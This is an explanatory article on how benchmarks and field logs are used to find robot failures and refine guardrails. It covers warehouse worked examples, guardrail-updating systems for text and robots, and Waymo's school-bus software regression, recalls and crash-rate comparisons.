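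Q-DEG repairs some scenes automatically. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate, and the search has moved the bowl across the table, the software makes the smallest change that puts the bowl next to the plate again. The method also gives a scene no credit if the policy fails all four attempts, since the task may be impossible and the team needs some successes to train on. But a policy that fails 90% of the time in a realistic scene has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row. A developer who used this rule for safety testing would discard many of the worst failures. It would be better to have a person try the task by remote control before discarding the scene.

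Goel and colleagues limited how far their software could move points on an object when searching for shapes that are hard to grasp. The resulting shapes were closer to the originals but still reduced grasping success by 58%, compared with 76% without the limit.

Generated video may also hide failures. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that a robot world model scored 79.1% on a measure of optimism about failures. Training on counterfactual failures lowered the score to 46.9%, compared with 66.9% after training on the same number of failures from the policy's own runs. The Veo simulator, by contrast, predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

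World models are also poor at distinguishing types of failure. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested how well they could compare five policies by the frequency of each type of failure. Results from seven models had average correlations of −0.10 to 0.40 with the reference results, which had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. Generated video is a good source of ideas for tests, but engineers should confirm important failures on a real robot.

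### Small fleets and private failures

If the 100 warehouse robots encounter a failure every five days, an operator with five robots will encounter it about every 100 days. If that operator updates its robots every 14 days, each version has only a 13% chance of encountering the failure before the next version replaces it.

The SureSim method of Badithela and colleagues uses simulation to reduce the number of real trials needed, but it requires a reasonably accurate simulator, which a small operator may not be able to build. Public collections of failures cost less, but their lessons may not transfer to another robot. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialised failure detectors with the general-purpose models they were built from, and all five did worse.

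Small operators would benefit most from learning about other companies' failures, but firms have reasons to keep them private, including embarrassment, legal liability and customer privacy. Navasardyan and colleagues mention an earlier set of warehouse recordings that is not public. Waymo's dataset, a partial exception, gives outsiders 4,021 difficult driving segments with city names hidden, and other teams have used it to compare their driving models. However, the segments don't necessarily show mistakes by Waymo's software.

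Robot companies could likewise share the situation in which a robot failed without sharing a record of the failure itself. For example, another company could print Goel and colleagues' plug shapes and test its own robots on them without seeing footage of the original failure. A warehouse could share a sample of the new shrink-wrap. Sharing is harder when a failure depends on a whole scene, such as a busy aisle, because a recording detailed enough to recreate the scene may also identify the workers in it.

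## How benchmarks and logs together refine guardrails

Once engineers have found an edge case, they have to decide what to change. A guardrail is often the quickest thing to repair, because they can edit it without retraining the policy. In mathematical terms, a guardrail is a function *G* that the robot's software applies to every action the policy proposes:

*ã* = *G*(*a*, *s*, *C*, *e*).

Here *a* is the proposed action, *s* is the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings, *C* is the set of constraints in force, *e* is the evidence about how reliable the estimate is, and *ã* is the action that reaches the motors. Or lists five possible decisions: authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback such as a controlled stop, or escalate to a person.

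### Five things engineers can change

| Change | Warehouse example | When it is the right repair |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Raise the alarm at a lower slip score | The monitor ranks failures above normal work, but the cut-off is badly placed |
| A written rule | "Never shelve bleach near ammonia" | The danger depends on what the objects are |
| A motion constraint | Cap the speed where something blocks the view | Engineers can state the danger as a distance, speed or force |
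| The operating conditions | No glass in dim aisles | The robots fail there and no tested repair is ready |
| The policy | Retrain on shrink-wrapped jars | The policy proposes the wrong action so often that a guardrail would have to step in constantly |

Setting a new threshold takes minutes, but it only trades missed failures against false alarms. It can't help if the monitor gives slipping jars lower failure scores than firmly held ones.

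Written rules work only if the model follows them. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that control robots, found that the models had flagged the hazard before most of their unsafe actions, so another warning that bleach is dangerous may achieve little. The paper suggests checking each command to the robot instead, for example by comparing every placement with the warehouse's records of what is on the shelf.

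Restricting the operating conditions is the bluntest fix, since people then have to take over the work the robots no longer do. Good tests can keep the restriction narrow. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure, fits a statistical model of the risk, and proposes using it to set operating limits. The warehouse might learn from such tests that glass is a problem only in aisles below a certain brightness.

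If the fault is in the policy, retraining needs a specific target. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that identifies the most common failure, makes it the target of the next round of data collection, and links any change after retraining to the data engineers added. The warehouse can also use the repairs in sequence by banning glass from dim aisles today, retraining the policy on dim aisles for the next version, and lifting the ban if that version passes the tests.

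### The loop, step by step

1. **Collect.** Save every alarm, guardrail intervention and complaint, plus a random sample of tasks without alarms.
2. **Label.** Record what happened, how serious it was and whether the guardrail was right. For an intervention, this requires a counterfactual label.
3. **Group by cause.** Put two failures together if one repair would probably fix both.
4. **Reproduce.** Turn each group into a test, and confirm that the current version fails it.
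5. **Propose a change.** Choose the narrowest repair that addresses the cause, and write down how many failures it should prevent and how many false stops it may add.
6. **Test the change** on new cases, held-out old cases and ordinary operation.
7. **Release it to a few robots.**
8. **Widen or revert,** according to limits set before the release.

The check in step 4 is the easiest to skip. If the current version passes the new test, the test has not captured the failure, so a pass by the repaired version does not show that the repair worked.

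A guardrail change creates a new version even if the policy stays the same. The developer should avoid releasing it on the same day as new weights, so that the engineers know which change to suspect if the robots stop more often.

In a small release, five robots do 2,000 tasks in two days. If false stops rise from 5% to 8% of tasks, the engineers will see about 160 instead of 100, which is far outside normal variation. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has only a 2% chance of appearing. The release therefore shows whether the robots can still work under the new guardrail, while evidence that the guardrail prevents the rare failure has to come mostly from the tests.

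### Why the tests need three sets of cases

New test cases show whether the repair works. They should include variations of the failure and similar situations in which the robot should continue. If every test with shrink-wrap ends in a dropped jar, a guardrail that stops the robot whenever it sees shrink-wrap will get a perfect score.

*Held-out old cases* are earlier cases that engineers did not use to choose or tune the repair. They show whether the repair has broken something that used to work.

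*Ordinary operation* is a random sample of the fleet's normal work. It shows how much the guardrail interferes with the great majority of tasks, which would have gone fine without it.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* describes a guardrail for simulated robot arms that reduced safety violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks. The researchers had accidentally placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, so the guardrail was cancelling the arm's movements. They had recorded violations and blocked actions but not whether the robot finished its task.

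A second fault made matters worse, because the software reported to the guardrail that the arm was at the centre of the forbidden zone at every step, wherever it really was. After the team supplied the true positions, the guardrail still cancelled the whole action on 75% to 100% of steps, and no task succeeded. Even without the guardrail, only one of the six tasks had a trained policy that ever succeeded, and it did so just 2% of the time, so the cancelled actions are better evidence of the problem than the lost successes. Two quick checks would have exposed both faults: running a movement known to be good through the guardrail, and comparing the position the guardrail receives with the one the robot reports.

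### A worked example: the blocked aisle

Or's warehouse robot, described earlier, needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, but a pallet hid part of the aisle, so the robot could rely on only 0.8 m being clear. The old rule let the robot proceed because it compared the stopping distance with the 2 m shown on an outdated map.

The stopping formula was right and the clearance was wrong, so the engineers should change how the rule treats uncertainty. Or proposes checking an action against every state that the evidence allows and judging it by the worst. Let

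*c* = (distance needed to stop) − (free distance),

so that the action is acceptable only if *c* is zero or less. On the map's figures, *c* is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05 m. But the free distance could be as little as 0.8 m, and then *c* is +0.15 m, so the revised rule does not authorize the movement.

The robot could stop, or it could slow down until its stopping distance fits. With reaction delay *τ* (0.25 seconds), braking *b* (1.6 m/s²), margin *m* (0.2 m) and reliable free distance *d*, the highest permitted speed is

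*v* = *b*(√(*τ*² + 2(*d* − *m*)/*b*) − *τ*).

For *d* = 0.8 m this gives 1.04 m/s, so the robot has to slow down by only 13%.

To reproduce the failure, the tests have to vary the braking and the delay, or the old rule will pass them. Without the margin, the robot travels 0.75 m before it stops, so a replay with the standard figures ends with the robot 5 cm short of any obstacle. If a dusty floor reduces the braking to 1.4 m/s², the robot needs 0.81 m and hits the obstacle.

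Suppose the engineers build 200 such tests, each with an object in the hidden part of the aisle, and compare the old rule with the two possible repairs. They also run both repairs on a day of recorded tasks and note when each would have acted. The results below are invented.

| | Old rule | Stop | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 200 new cases | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| New failures in 400 held-out old cases | – | 6 | 0 |
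| Extra stops in a day of ordinary work | – | 600 | 0 |
| Extra slowdowns in a day of ordinary work | – | 0 | 600 |

Both repairs prevent most of the collisions, and the difference between two and three is too small to matter. In the held-out cases, however, a robot that stops in the aisle blocks the others. If an operator needs two minutes to restart each stopped robot, 600 stops a day take 20 hours of work. The engineers should choose the slowdown, which adds about 0.6 seconds each time a robot slows over five metres, or six minutes a day for the whole fleet.

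If an object is in the hidden space once in every 1,000 blocked views, the old rule would cause a collision about every 11 days and the new one about every 111 days. Even the old rule would have a 28% chance of causing no collisions in 14 days, so two weeks without one would not confirm that the repair worked. The evidence about collisions comes from the tests, while the logs show the number of blocked views and the burden of responding to them.

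The new rule still assumes that the hidden object is not moving. A robot travelling at 1.04 m/s takes 0.9 seconds to stop, and in that time a worker walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers about 1.3 m, which is more than the space available. The rule cannot make that encounter safe, so to protect people the warehouse would have to change the operating conditions, for example by keeping workers out of the aisle while robots use it or by forbidding pallets at the corner.

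### One hazard list for tests and field results

If the benchmark team and the operations team keep separate lists of problems, each can believe a hazard is under control because its own evidence looks good. A shared list has one entry for each hazard, with evidence from both teams side by side. These entries are also invented.

| Hazard | Benchmark | Field record | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
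| Wrapped jar slips | Fails 2 of 100 | 12% of wrapped jars slipped | Rebuild the test |
| Object behind a pallet | Fails 30 of 200 | No collisions in 8,400 blocked views | Repair the guardrail |
| Bleach jug tips over | Fails 20 of 100 | None tipped in 500 checked tasks | Investigate the simulator |
| Bleach under ammonia | No test | One found by a shelf inspector | Write a test |

When the robots pass the benchmark but fail in the field, evaluators should normally trust the field result. Somebody saw the jars slip, so the benchmark is missing whatever makes them slip.

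In the opposite case, where the benchmark shows a higher failure rate than the logs, which one to trust depends on how often the robots met the hazard. If an object is behind the pallet once in 1,000 blocked views, 8,400 views include about eight real encounters, too few to show that the benchmark is wrong. For the bleach jugs, however, about 100 of the 500 would have tipped at the simulated failure rate. Reviewers checked every one of those tasks, so silent failures cannot explain the gap. The simulator is probably wrong, and paired simulated and real trials would show by how much.

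If the benchmark and log results for a hazard differ, the hazard should stay open under the more cautious result until someone has explained the difference. Averaging the results would hide the fact that one of the measurements is faulty.

### Robot guardrails patched from recordings

In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) ran a version of this loop on real robots. They chose three tasks that people find very hard to do by remote control: carrying a plate of eight tomatoes with two arms, passing a marker between grippers and standing it upright, and pouring from a wine bottle into a glass.

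An AI coding agent read a description of each task and the remote-control software, predicted what might go wrong, and wrote guardrail code to filter the operator's commands. A person then made ten attempts with the guardrail running. The agent studied the videos, the robot's positions, and the commands before and after filtering, then patched the code. After ten more attempts, it patched the code again.

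| Successes in ten attempts | Tomatoes | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guardrail written by an expert | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent's first version | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| After one patch | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| After two patches | 7 | 9 | 9 |

The improvement on the wine task is far too large to be chance. On the tomato task, patching gained one success in ten, which could easily be chance. The operator may also have improved with practice.

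The diagnoses are more informative than the totals because they show that several faults came from guardrails that were too strict. On the wine task, the first version used the wrong up direction and held the glass and bottle at their tilt limits of 12 and 28 degrees while the operator was still trying to pick them up. The agent corrected the direction and applied the strict limit on the glass only during pouring. The next recordings showed the operator's wrist turning to about 103 degrees while the bottle stopped at about 88, so the agent amplified the bottle's tilt. On the marker task, a vertical speed limit of 0.08 m/s made the robot lag behind the operator, so the agent raised the limit to 0.20 m/s.

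The agent could detect these faults because the recordings contained both the proposed and the filtered commands. With only the filtered commands, it could not have told whether the guardrail had blocked a pour or the operator had never tried to pour.

Song and colleagues then trained VLAs on the recordings and ran each policy with and without the final guardrails. Their best policy succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts with the guardrails and 8 of 30 without. The guardrails helped a weaker policy much less. That policy, trained on recordings made without guardrails, succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts with them and none of 30 without.

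These experiments measured task success rather than safety, and the team did not test whether a patch had broken an older case. The guardrails also use data only from the robot's own joints and grippers while it works, so they would not detect a jar slipping. But the experiments show that software can turn a batch of recordings into a working guardrail patch without a person writing the diagnosis.

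### Amending written rules

An earlier project applied a similar process to plain-language rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark and a way to write "constitutions", lists of rules that engineers put at the start of a model's prompt.

The process began with ordinary photographs from homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, and a rule against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. To amend a rule, a language model described a situation in which following it would be wrong, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated this until it could find no more exceptions.

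Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a model using the rules agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. Amending the rules raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6% for one generated constitution, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from training cases and measured agreement on separate test cases. However, 84.3% was the highest score from a large set of constitutions, so some of its lead is probably luck.

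The amended rules became longer and more general. "Minimize harm" covers more situations than "do not injure a human being", but it leaves more to the model's judgement and is harder to test. The models studied are now old, and the questions tested their judgement rather than their actions. Sermanet and colleagues also proposed a separate "safety brain" to check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but did not build it.

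### Faster loops in text systems

The most complete evidence about self-updating guardrails comes from systems that screen text. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) kept a guardrail model fixed and gave it a growing memory of rules learned from its reported mistakes. In simulated deployments on three benchmarks, the guardrail's average F1 score on held-out cases rose from 0.818 to 0.962.

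To keep a single complaint from becoming a broad rule, LiSA models each rule's accuracy as a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, where *s* is the number of later cases that support the rule and *c* is the number that contradict it. It uses the rule only if a low quantile of this distribution is high enough. For a rule with no contradicting cases, the 5% quantile is 0.22 with one supporting case and 0.87 with 20. When the team reversed 20% of the reported labels, LiSA still scored 0.917, compared with 0.854 without this check.

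LiSA also writes narrow rules where similar cases need different answers. Removing these rules reduced the score to 0.931. For the warehouse, "slow down for shrink-wrapped glass" is probably a better rule than "slow down for shrink-wrap", if the logs show that wrapped paper towels are harmless.

In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) edited the rules directly. Their system broadens a rule that misses a related case, writes a new one for an unrelated case, narrows a rule that causes false alarms, merges duplicates, and restores the old set if the F1 score falls. Starting from 100 labelled conversations, it reduced the number of rules from 23 to six and raised the score from 82% to 93%. On 652 new conversations it scored 91%.

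Only one of the three systems has run in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor sells to businesses that use chatbots. When people confirm a new kind of attack or harmful content, AI agents generate about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the guardrail. The system releases the retrained guardrail only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If two attempts fail, people take over.

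From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Six rounds the team studied in detail took 16 to 24 hours each, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Each round of retraining starts from the original base model, so engineers can discard a bad version without it affecting the next one.

A warehouse could copy the release rule, the narrow rules and the easy way back, but it will not be able to refine its guardrails as quickly. Language models can write thousands of realistic chat messages overnight, but a realistic test with a slipping jar needs an accurate physics simulation or a real robot. A new text guardrail can be tested on exactly the same message, whereas replaying a robot recording cannot show how the task would have ended under a new guardrail. Stopping a robot is also riskier than blocking a message,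 which only annoys someone, because a sudden stop can make a humanoid fall over.

LiSA calls a language model, which may also take too long when a jar is already slipping. The method would suit less urgent decisions better, such as which shelf to store the bleach on.

### How the loop can go wrong

Each time engineers choose a guardrail by its test score, the score becomes a little too optimistic. If three guardrails each succeed 70% of the time and engineers try each one ten times, the highest of the three scores will average 82%. Song and colleagues' rule for choosing the final guardrail has this weakness because it selects the round with the most successes in ten attempts and reports the result of those same attempts.

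*Lattice* has a more direct data leak. Its improvement stage raised the score from 86% to 93% on 100 conversations about ethics. The text describes a held-out check, but the published algorithm uses the same conversations to find gaps in the rules and to calculate both scores. The 91% from the earlier stage is better evidence because those 652 conversations were not used to write the rules.

The safeguard is to keep some cases sealed until the final decision and to replace them as engineers learn their contents. All recordings of one event must also stay in the same set. If one camera's view of a falling jar is in the tuning set and another's is in the sealed set, the guardrail will be tested on an event already used to tune it.

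A check before release is the main defence against updates that break cases the system used to handle, but it also rejects good updates. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, the check blocked all 12 deliberately damaged versions but also rejected 22.5% of the others, some of which may have been worse by chance. Releasing every version and reverting when performance dropped by more than 15% caught nine of the 12. The three it missed were all in the same run, where the drops were too small to trigger a reversion.

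Small losses can also add up. A rule that allows a five-point loss per update would permit a 30-point loss over six. This did not happen at Sangfor, where the score on the first new threat stayed above 95 through all six rounds. A developer with 26 updates a year should still compare each version with both a fixed reference and the previous version.

False stops can accumulate across updates. Suppose each of 26 updates adds a rule that wrongly stops 0.2% of tasks, and the rules act independently. Each update looks harmless, but after a year the robots wrongly stop on about 5% of tasks, or about 1,000 times a day. A single limit on the total rate of false stops guards against this. Once the limit is reached, engineers have to narrow an old rule before they can add a new one.

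Harmless cases that closely resemble dangerous ones make it easier to narrow a guardrail. Sangfor's guardrail wrongly blocked 67% of harmless role-play messages before its update for attacks disguised as role-play. After training on harmful and harmless examples in the same style, it blocked under 2% of harmless messages and still caught about 98% of the attacks. Deleting rules that never trigger, as *Lattice* does, is riskier for robots, because a rule about bleach and ammonia might not trigger for a year and still be worth keeping.

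A guardrail can hide a worse policy. With its guardrail on, Song and colleagues' best policy carried the tomatoes successfully seven times in ten. With the guardrail off, it never succeeded. Someone who saw only the first result could not tell how much the policy depended on the guardrail, or how little room was left for the next policy to be worse.

Developers should therefore use the logged proposals to track guardrail interventions per 1,000 tasks for each version. They can also test the policy with the guardrail off, in a simulator or with empty boxes. A rise in dangerous proposals should count against a release even if the number of accidents stays the same.

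### Should safety be outside the policy or in its training?

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue for a safety mechanism separate from the model. Training makes bad behaviour less likely but does not rule it out, and its examples cover only a tiny part of what a system will meet. Engineers can inspect an external constraint and adjust it without retraining the model. Roboticists have long put such constraints around controllers that already work well, because sensors are imperfect and small errors build up.

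They also acknowledge a trade-off between how many situations a guardrail covers and how strongly it can be enforced. A speed limit is easy to enforce but does not address peanut allergies, while "avoid harm" covers both speed and allergies but provides very little enforcement. Their own framework, which they used for small talk, autism therapy and calming distressed pupils, offers no absolute guarantees.

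Sinha and colleagues argue that safety should shape a robot's training data, model and hardware from the start, with guardrails as one layer among several, rather than being added once the robot is capable. Robot training data today consists mostly of successes, so a policy may have been trained on no examples of dangerous mistakes. A guardrail can stop such a policy from acting, but it often cannot supply an alternative action. Song and colleagues' weakest policy succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts with guardrails on, which supports this point.

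*SayDo* gives each side some support. Because the models usually noticed the hazard before acting, a check on their commands could catch many of the unsafe actions. But three models with private weights did not become less safe as the tests moved from chat to robot control, perhaps because their developers' safety training had covered acting as well as talking. If so, a modest amount of safety training with robots might help the other models too.

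The case for an external guardrail is stronger when engineers can express the danger in numbers. A tested speed limit keeps working after every update to the policy, provided that its sensors and brakes work. Nobody can write enough rules for dangers that depend on context, so preventing them has to depend mainly on training, and external checks can cover only the hazards engineers have already listed.

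A developer can also use the guardrail to improve training. Each time the speed limit acts, the policy has commanded too high a speed, and the recording of that situation can go into the next round of training. If the next version reaches the limit less often in the same aisles, the policy has probably learned to slow down by itself. The limit should still stay in place, because it barely interferes when the robot is already driving slowly enough.

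## Robotaxis as a test of the loop

Waymo runs a loop like this on public roads, and outsiders can check some of the results because US rules require the company to report its crashes and recalls. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. But they kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix meant to prevent it.

### Driver, simulator and critic

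Waymo's process uses three AI models. The *driver* plans the car's path, the *simulator* generates traffic for the driver to practise in, and the *critic* judges how well it drove. Waymo makes all three by adapting one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each job. It then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted ones, which are too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles.

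The loop starts when the critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates a better alternative for each flagged event and trains the driver on it. It then tests the new driver in the simulator, uses the critic to check the fix, and releases the new version after a safety review. A second loop runs entirely in simulation, where the driver learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, unlike traffic in a replayed recording.

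Each car also has a guardrail, which Waymo calls an onboard validation layer. Waymo says this separate AI-based system checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The foundation model makes these checks easier because it outputs a readable list of objects and lanes as well as internal numbers that only another network can use.

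### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, describes the review that comes before a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the same criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle models.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
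| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
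| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowdowns and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, including success rates per encounter |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each reported bug could plausibly cause |
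| Risk management | Risks from missing or weak requirements, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New risks found after release, which can lead Waymo to suspend service |

A committee of senior managers reviews the twelve results and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit how fast the release spreads, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided among cities. No formula combines the results and no criterion outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues mention that a single event has blocked a deployment in the past.

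Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review, but the paper omits them. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on the measures and then on minimum scores.

Some of the evidence in a review comes from earlier versions that Waymo considers similar enough to the new one. As with the warehouse robots, this evidence is useful only if the update has not changed the relevant behaviour. An update in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

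### A regression at the school bus stop

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

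The older feature was the same as before, but a change in its input made it dangerous. An engineer who retested only the prediction method could therefore easily have missed the problem.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September its field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. A news report showed a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same day that stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus near children getting off. The two descriptions differ, so these may be separate events. The news report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), notes that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and rates the likelihood of earlier, similar incidents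 as high.

In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and it reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. That was 56 days after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district listed 19 violations in a letter to Waymo and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The district wrote that the software updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to GovTech. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which did not change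 how they drove because all of them already had the new software.

### After the fix

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

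This failure had a different cause from the one in the recall. The car waited, as it should have, until a remote staff member gave it the wrong answer. A simulation of the driving model alone would not have revealed the problem. Waymo could also close the bug report and still have cars passing school buses, which is a reason to track the hazard as well as the bug.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

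Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That is some evidence of progress, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it, and the first known event in September 2025 did not lead to one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Nobody outside the investigation knows how many incidents there were, because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Public counts are partial, with 19 violations recorded by Austin's schools and six by Atlanta's. The causes of the later incidents are also unknown, but could include mistakes by remote assistants, an incomplete repair, or faults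 unrelated to the August update.

"Most" also doesn't show that the problem got worse, because the cars drove much further after the fix. At two million miles a week, they covered about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, compared with at least 90 million in the first half of 2026. The 90 million figure comes from comparing Waymo's current mileage with the total for December 2025 in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

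With five times as many miles after the fix as before it, incidents per mile fell unless more than five sixths of the incidents came after the fix. If 60% did, the rate fell by 70%, and if 90% did, it rose by 80%. Miles are only a rough substitute for encounters with school buses, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a different period. Violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would settle the question. Waymo's seventh criterion already allows for measuring success per encounter, but the company has not published this figure.

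### Closed ramps and construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, in which some cars drove past closure signs and into freeway construction zones.

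This time Waymo temporarily restricted where the cars could drive. In Austin, the equivalent would have been to keep the cars off the road at school travel times, as the district had asked.

### The crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

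| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The Waymo figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. They come from crash reports that NHTSA requires, and the serious-injury figure also uses police reports. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven, and Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about the construction-zone failures.

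Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%, so most of the difference does not come from the adjustment. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Other researchers have also found lower rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes. If these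 were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would give a range of about 60% to 76% for the overall reduction.

Cars with modern safety features crash less, whoever is driving. Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a new robotaxi could crash less than the average car because of its automatic brakes, even if its driving software made it less safe. Insurance data partly address this concern. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than human drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

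Other limits are harder to remove. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. Koopman and Widen put the US average at about one per 74 million miles, so human drivers would average between three and four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo drove those miles with many software versions, and a single bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

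IIHS concluded that federal monitoring is inadequate for a large expansion of robotaxis, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). IIHS researchers had to classify crashes from written descriptions, and the abstract of their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

### Fewer injuries and the same mistake

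The crash statistics and the school-bus violations are compatible because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in the injury figures.

If all 25 school-bus violations recorded by the Austin and Atlanta schools had injured someone, it would be a scandal, but Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would barely change. At the rates above, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and Waymo had about 182. Adding 25 would bring Waymo's total to about 207 and lower the reduction from 82% to 80%.

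Common types of crash dominate the total. Human drivers would have had an estimated 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo's cars had 15, and that difference accounts for nearly half of the overall improvement. A company can therefore do very well on average by avoiding common collisions and still handle a less common situation badly.

Human drivers pass school buses for many different reasons, and a ticket may make one driver more careful. Waymo's cars share their software, as the warehouse robots do, so every car running the August release had the same fault, and one successful repair can correct the whole fleet.

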